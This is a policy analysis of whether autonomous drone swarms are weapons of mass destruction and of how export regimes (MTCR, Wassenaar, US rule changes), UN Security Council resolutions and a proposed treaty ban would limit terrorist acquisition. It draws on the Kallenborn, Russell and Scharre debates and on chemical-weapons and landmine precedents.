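### What the label means

Seth Carus reviewed the history of the term "weapons of mass destruction" and found 20 definitions in use by the US government alone. The definitions are based on the type of weapon, its effects or both. Carus prefers a UN definition that covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect". A UN commission adopted it in 1948, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979).

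Kallenborn finds the formula too loose because chemical and biological weapons can kill one person or thousands, so a handgun could be "comparable" to a pellet of ricin. That reading is rather literal, given that the formula is about mass destruction. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, offers the more sensible reading that a swarm becomes a WMD once it is large enough to match the destructiveness of the listed weapons. Viveros Álvarez also argues that no operator could meaningfully control thousands of drones.

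American criminal law is much broader. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines weapons of mass destruction to include "any destructive device", which covers ordinary bombs and grenades, and sets no minimum number of casualties. The definitions therefore lead to very different classifications of the two swarms in the calculation, if both carry ordinary explosives.

| Definition | A state's 10,000 autonomous drones | A small group's 50 autonomous drones |
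|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only | No | No |
| UN formula of 1948 | Arguably | Probably not |
| Kallenborn's test | Yes | Probably not |
| U.S. Code | Yes | Yes, and one drone is enough |

American prosecutors could therefore treat a terrorist's single explosive drone as a WMD without relying on Kallenborn's argument. The consequences he emphasises mostly concern states. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict where states may place WMD without defining the term, so both would apply to AFADS if they were classed as WMD. Viveros Álvarez hopes the stigma of the label would also discourage states from using swarms, but it may not discourage a group that wants to spread fear.

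Kallenborn cites other scholars who would drop the term "weapons of mass destruction" altogether: Christian Enemark, Neil Narang, and Susan Martin and Scott Sagan. The argument is that the label groups together weapons that differ in their physics, their destructive power and the policies needed against them, and that politicians can exploit the confusion. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government accused Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons. Critics argue that calling these "WMD" made the public fear them as if they were nuclear.

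Kallenborn's reply, *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, concedes that the term is vague but argues that its replacements have similar faults. "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) puts an acid attack in the same category as a bomb that destroys a city. It also provides no test for when to add a new weapon, which a government would need to decide whether swarms belong.

On Iraq, Kallenborn points to a 2012 *Washington Post* poll about Syria. Only 17% of respondents favoured American military involvement, but 63% did if Syria used chemical weapons against its people. He concludes that people do not need the WMD label to support intervention, since the question named chemical weapons instead. The poll is weaker evidence than he suggests. By 2012 Americans had for years heard officials call chemical weapons WMD, and the label may have shaped their answers even though the question did not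 use it. His point about new weapons is more persuasive, although it shows only that governments need some test for them, and they could adopt one under another name.

### What states have done with swarms

States have since used swarms in war, but these uses do not fully test either premise. Israel was the first, in May 2021. According to Viveros Álvarez, its drones located Hamas militants and passed the positions to missile units on the ground, so other weapons carried out the strikes. The Cipher Brief cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Ukraine has begun deploying AI-powered swarms.

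Most drones in the war in Ukraine do not form swarms. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* describes both armies using cheap, expendable drones on a mass scale, and CEPA's *Drone Swarms Herald an Age of Excitement and Angst* distinguishes such mass use from swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another. In July 2026, Choussat wrote that people still piloted most small drones directly and left only the last part of the attack to software. A Small Wars Journal headline from June 2026, "Line Crossed? Fully Autonomous Drones Kill Russian Soldiers", suggests that some drones were already fully autonomous, but a drone can choose its own target without belonging to a swarm.

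The war partly supports the scaling premise. States can build and use drones in enormous numbers, and those drones cause mass casualties over time, but none of these sources describes an AFADS causing mass casualties in a single attack. The premise about civilians has more support, because Choussat finds that armies still need people to tell friend from enemy on the battlefield. Choussat also thinks terrorists might build or acquire large numbers of drones, perhaps with a state's help, but offers no example of a group that has built a swarm.

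The Cipher Brief's *The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares* reports that Kallenborn considers an attack with a large number of drones plausible in the near future. The 2020 study limited its claim to AFADS, but the abstract of his later handbook chapter in *Swarming Drones* calls drone swarms in general "new weapons of mass destruction". The abstract also notes that swarms are vulnerable to information countermeasures and need a strong industrial base, which few armed groups have unless a state provides it.

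## What export controls and a treaty could each prevent

Governments already license exports of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They have no treaty on autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they agreed only to draft an instrument, without settling whether it would be legally binding. Export controls can stop a sale if the exporting government wants them to. A treaty banning autonomous weapons could prevent them from being made at all, but only in countries that accept the ban. Neither measure does much to stop someone from buying a camera drone in a shop and converting it into a weapon at home.

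### Limits on range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement begun in 1987, aims to limit the spread of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction. Its 35 members classify missiles and drones by range and payload. The MTCR handbook (2017) reserves the "greatest restraint" for Category I, which includes complete systems with a range over 300 kilometres and a payload over 500 kilograms. Members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting these systems, according to Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025). Category II covers systems with the same range but a smaller payload, which governments judge case by case. Drones that meet neither standard are outside the regime, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

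These thresholds make sense for nuclear warheads, but they apply to each aircraft separately. Ten thousand small drones could together carry far more explosive than one Category I missile and still escape control. The long-range drones that the Houthis have fired at Saudi Arabia fly far enough to fall under Category II, but Iran, which supplies the group, is not a member.

Forty-two states coordinate export controls on conventional arms through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has one list for munitions and another for dual-use goods. Members copy the lists into national law and decide on each licence themselves. Global Affairs Canada, for example, combines the Wassenaar lists with that of the Missile Technology Control Regime in one guide. The guide's munitions list covers drones "specially designed or modified for military use", so exporting a factory-made autonomous weapon would require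 a licence. China, the largest maker of civilian drones, belongs to neither regime.

Export controls on civilian drones depend mainly on endurance. Until 2026, the American dual-use control list covered drones that could fly beyond the operator's sight and stay up for an hour, or for half an hour if they could also handle strong gusts. These criteria applied regardless of who or what selected the target.

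### American changes in 2025 and 2026

The United States has loosened its controls on both large and small drones. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes how, in 2020, the first Trump administration began treating some Category I drones, all slower than 800 kilometres per hour, as Category II. Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that the latest change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. A terrorist cell could hardly operate an MQ-9, which needs a runway and a trained crew. The change matters mainly because more governments will hold armed drones that they could lose or pass on.

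US export rules on small drones changed twice in 2026. An interim rule in the Federal Register (2026) let exporters send commercial drones with an endurance of under an hour to most Wassenaar members without a licence, because buyers could easily get them elsewhere. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, raised the endurance threshold to three hours and dropped the wind test. *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says the old control-list entry had covered most commercially available drones. Those with under three hours' endurance and under 300 kilometres' range can now go to most destinations without a licence.

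Exporters still need licences for certain military users and for drones with sensitive thermal cameras or navigation equipment. According to Steptoe, if they have modified a drone for a military customer by adding even one feature that civilian versions lack, they should also check whether stricter military controls apply. Software that selects human targets would presumably be such a feature.

The January rule changes probably make little difference to what terrorists can buy. The bureau expected them to cut licence applications by only 30 a year, and armed groups were already buying parts on the open market. But when a sale no longer needs a licence, officials lose a chance to check the buyer before the goods leave.

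Software is harder to control than aircraft. Both regimes exempt software in the public domain, and anyone can download programs that recognise people or vehicles in images. Russell (2022) concluded in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that once someone adapts such code for killing, governments have no practical way to stop it from spreading. He proposed that they control the physical drones instead.

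### Diversion and the duty not to arm terrorists

Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires the exporting state to assess the risk of diversion and consider ways to reduce it, such as demanding more documents or refusing the sale. If the state later detects a diversion, it must act, for instance by warning the affected countries. Under Article 7, it must also assess whether the weapons could help someone commit a terrorist offence, and refuse the export if it finds an "overriding risk". The CCW's 2019 guiding principle is much weaker, since a government need only consider the risk of terrorist acquisition.

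The Arms Trade Treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, including combat aircraft, missiles and small arms. Large armed drones clearly fall within these categories, but camera quadcopters do not. Article 11 applies only to transfers, so it does not cover a weapon that an army buys at home and stores badly. Iran, Russia and the United States are not parties to the treaty.

The UN Security Council can bind every member state. In Resolution 1373 (2001), it required all states to refrain from supporting terrorists and to eliminate the supply of weapons to them. Resolution 2370 (2017) reaffirmed that duty and condemned the flow of weapons, including drones and their components, to ISIL and Al-Qaida. The ban on arming terrorists covers any weapon, including autonomous ones, although Resolution 2370 has no specific provision on autonomy. The resolution's practical measures, such as securing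 and tracing small arms, are mostly recommendations.

Bans on arming terrorist groups are hard to enforce. The UN Security Council has prohibited arms supplies to the Houthis since 2015, and Iran has supplied them anyway. A state can also deny that a group it arms is a terrorist group.

### Whether the WMD label would bring in Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, contains the kind of controls that governments might want for swarms. It requires every state to outlaw the manufacture, acquisition and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and to account for related materials, secure them and control their export. Because the resolution lists these weapons by type, calling a swarm with ordinary explosives a WMD would not bring it under the resolution.

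UN Security Council Resolution 1540 would already cover a swarm carrying a chemical agent, because the agent is a chemical weapon. The resolution also covers "means of delivery", which include unmanned systems specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A state could choose to apply the same rules to other swarms domestically, but only a new Security Council decision could oblige other states to do so.

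When Kallenborn proposed the WMD label in his Modern War Institute article, he asked the United States to put armed, autonomous swarms within the remit of its counter-WMD bodies, add them to export-control regimes, punish violators and seek treaty norms against their use. He did not rely on Resolution 1540, and governments could do all of this without settling what counts as a WMD.

A new Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 might be easier to get than a general ban. Resolution 1540 restricts private groups without limiting states' own arsenals, which is one reason the permanent members could agree on it. Russia and the United States, which have resisted binding rules in Geneva, would have less to lose from a similar resolution on autonomous weapons than from a ban. But states would keep their weapons, so the risk of diversion would remain.

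### What a ban would add

Campaigners for a ban want to reduce the supply of autonomous weapons. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* argues that once major military powers start making these weapons, the weapons will appear on the black market and then reach terrorists. If no army orders them, there are no military stocks to steal or surplus to sell. Fewer engineers learn how to build them, and nobody funds the long testing that a clandestine cell can't do itself.

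A ban could also stigmatise the weapon. The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* argues this from the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. Those weapons carry a severe stigma, even though some states have breached the bans or not joined them. Stigma matters little to a group that wants to cause horror, but it may matter to the group's sponsor or to a company considering entering the market.

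Treaties can reach private people through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Mine Ban Treaty both require their parties to penalise prohibited activities by people under their jurisdiction. Killing people with a drone is already a crime everywhere, but with a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, police could step in earlier, while someone is still building the weapon.

In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC proposed a new paragraph, 35 bis, that would make it illegal to develop or use an autonomous weapon that is triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians or wounded and surrendering fighters. It also fears that police forces would adopt them. It lists criminal and terrorist use last among its reasons,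 together with proliferation outside war, so its case for the ban does not depend on terrorism.

The trigger wording closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which covers mines that armed groups make themselves. The proposed paragraph could likewise cover home-made weapons. On its own, though, it would leave a large gap, because it prohibits developing and using these weapons but does not mention making, storing or transferring them. The draft the ICRC commented on had a separate clause covering these activities, which the chair apparently deleted a few weeks later. Without such a clause, a party could argue that it may still buy anti-personnel systems and keep them in a depot, where an armed group could find them.

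### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

The best-known argument about a ban and terrorism began with *Slaughterbots*, a film that Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017. In it, a company boss presents a tiny drone that recognises a face and kills with an explosive charge, and boasts that $25 million of drones could wipe out half a city. Unauthorised users soon obtain the weapons and carry out massacres.

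In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017), Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind American policy on autonomy in weapons, called the film effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he considered questionable or fanciful: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works against them, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre also argued that a ban would come too late for crude weapons, because the technology for converting hobby drones had already spread too widely to stop.

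Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre point by point in January 2018. They argued that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction and that the history of arms control counted against his pessimism about bans. In his final response, on the CNAS website (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react. He also expected more mass drone attacks by non-state groups, after the January 2018 attack on Russian bases in Syria and an attack in the Red Sea that used three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi tanker.

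The two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* interview (Crowder 2017), Russell said that anyone making a few dozen weapons might as well pilot them. Autonomy becomes necessary only at much larger numbers, and he wanted a treaty to keep large quantities off the market. By 2022 Russell saw no obvious way to stop small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons, which is close to Scharre's view of crude ones. The two sides still disagree about whether states will make autonomous weapons in bulk and then lose control of them.

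Events have weakened some of Scharre's objections. States now use small armed drones in very large numbers, although not as weapons of mass destruction. ISIL's seizures in Syria show that governments cannot always keep military weapons from terrorists, especially when a state collapses. His doubt about large coordinated attacks has held up better, since no group is known to have built a true swarm.

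Terrorists ignore treaties, and Robert J. Marks, the engineer who wrote the Mind Matters article, considers treaties useful only "among the honorable". But a ban would still restrict the factories, armies and exporters that might supply terrorists. It would fail where the supplier is also outside the treaty, as Iran might well be, or where the group needs only civilian goods.

### Checking compliance

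Verification is a more serious problem for a ban. Kallenborn notes in his Modern War Institute article that full autonomy exists mainly in code. An inspector could examine two identical drones without learning which one selects its own targets. A software update could also turn a piloted drone into an autonomous weapon after the inspection.

Kallenborn suggests requiring operators to authenticate through the control system and keeping firing mechanisms physically separate from the rest of the electronics. Russell similarly proposes that piloted weapons have no connection between their onboard processors and the firing circuit. Inspectors can check wiring more easily than code. This separation would also make a stolen weapon harder to convert to autonomous use, but it would not stop a group from wiring its own drone.

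Kallenborn and Russell have both considered narrower rules. Kallenborn's proposals concern only armed, fully autonomous swarms. Russell told Crowder that a partial ban might cover anti-personnel weapons and still permit autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat. The anti-personnel ban is better for preventing terrorism, because a group is more likely to steal or receive a few separate weapons than a working swarm, and a ban on swarms would still let armies stock separate weapons.

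### The record with chemical weapons and landmines

Russell's favourite precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, he told Crowder, but the convention prevents mass production. He gave much of the credit to the chemical industry, which has to check who its customers are. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable verification or requirements for industry, which he saw as a big weakness.

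The strongest evidence that a treaty can keep weapons from armed groups comes from Syria. Its government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and ships had removed its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes by June 2014, the month in which ISIL captured Mosul. A year earlier, those chemicals were still in Syria, where ISIL was seizing territory and bases. The treaty was only partly responsible for their removal, because the threat of American air strikes pushed Syria to join. The Syrian government also used chemical weapons again afterwards.

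The Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop ISIL from producing sulphur mustard and using chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, as a weapon in Iraq and Syria. But home-made chemical weapons have usually been much less deadly than their makers hoped. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained chemists and its own plant, killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, before the convention took effect.

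The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has a similar record. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost ended. Armed groups in Myanmar, Colombia and elsewhere still lay them, and many of these mines are improvised. More than fifty armed groups have signed a pledge with the Swiss organisation Geneva Call to give up mines. This suggests the stigma reaches some non-state actors, probably those that want recognition. But it can fade among states. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

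Both treaties reduced what groups could take from armies, but did not stop them from improvising weapons. An autonomous weapons ban would probably do the same, but would reduce the total danger less, because a civilian drone is already a good aircraft, whereas home-made nerve agent is much worse than the military product. Drone users also get better software whenever someone publishes it. A ban that copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's prohibitions but not its checks on industry would omit the part most relevant to civilian drones.

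### Two weapons compared

Suppose a company builds an anti-personnel autonomous weapon and wants to sell 500 to a foreign army. Suppose also that a small group buys twenty camera drones, arms them and adds software that selects people as targets. The table assumes a ban that covers production, storage and transfer and requires criminal penalties, which is more than the ICRC's paragraph provides by itself.

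| Stage | Export controls | Anti-personnel ban |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds the system | No effect | Illegal in countries that have joined |
| Company sells it abroad | Needs a licence, which the government can refuse | Illegal in countries that have joined |
| Group steals it from the foreign army | Exporter should have assessed the risk beforehand | Nothing to steal if that army's government has joined |
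| Outside sponsor gives it to the group | Little effect, though UN resolutions may forbid it | Little effect beyond stigma |
| Group buys civilian drones | Usually no licence | Legal |
| Group adds target-selection software | Little effect if the software is public | A crime, if police discover it |

The ban is clearly stronger against factory-made systems. Under export controls, the outcome depends on one official's judgement of a foreign army, perhaps years before a coup or a retreat. Russell makes the same point with the Kargu, a Turkish drone whose maker has advertised an "autonomous hit" capability. He argues that careful work against home-made weapons is pointless if a group can get a finished one from the manufacturer. He says Kargus reached non-state actors in Libya despite a UN arms embargo, although those actors fought on the recognised government's side. If the main producers stay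 out of the treaty, the ban loses its advantage, leaving only export controls.

Export controls and a treaty are both weak against converted civilian drones. The drones may never cross a border after the group buys them, and police can enforce a treaty's ban only if they find the workshop. An export licence requirement might expose a suspicious bulk purchase, but twenty drones is a small order, and several people could buy them separately.

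Governments can act on civilian drones without export controls or a treaty. Russell recommends that manufacturers identify their customers and build in hardware kill switches and geofencing, which keeps a drone out of certain areas. He also wants intelligence agencies to look for people stockpiling components. He admitted to Crowder that determined users can defeat any computer security measure, but still thought such measures worth having. They would be most useful against large purchases. Controls on explosives may do more against a small cell, since munitions are usually the hardest part of a drone attack.

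Counter-drone defences work whether the weapon came from a factory or a workshop. Mind Matters quotes Scharre's remark that chicken wire could stop the film's tiny drones. Choussat lists jamming, microwave weapons, guns, interceptor drones and nets among the defences now in use, but expects growing autonomy to make them less effective. Autonomy weakens jamming the most, because a weapon that selects its own target may have no radio link to jam. Nets and interceptors do not depend on a radio link, but a city cannot put them around every crowd.
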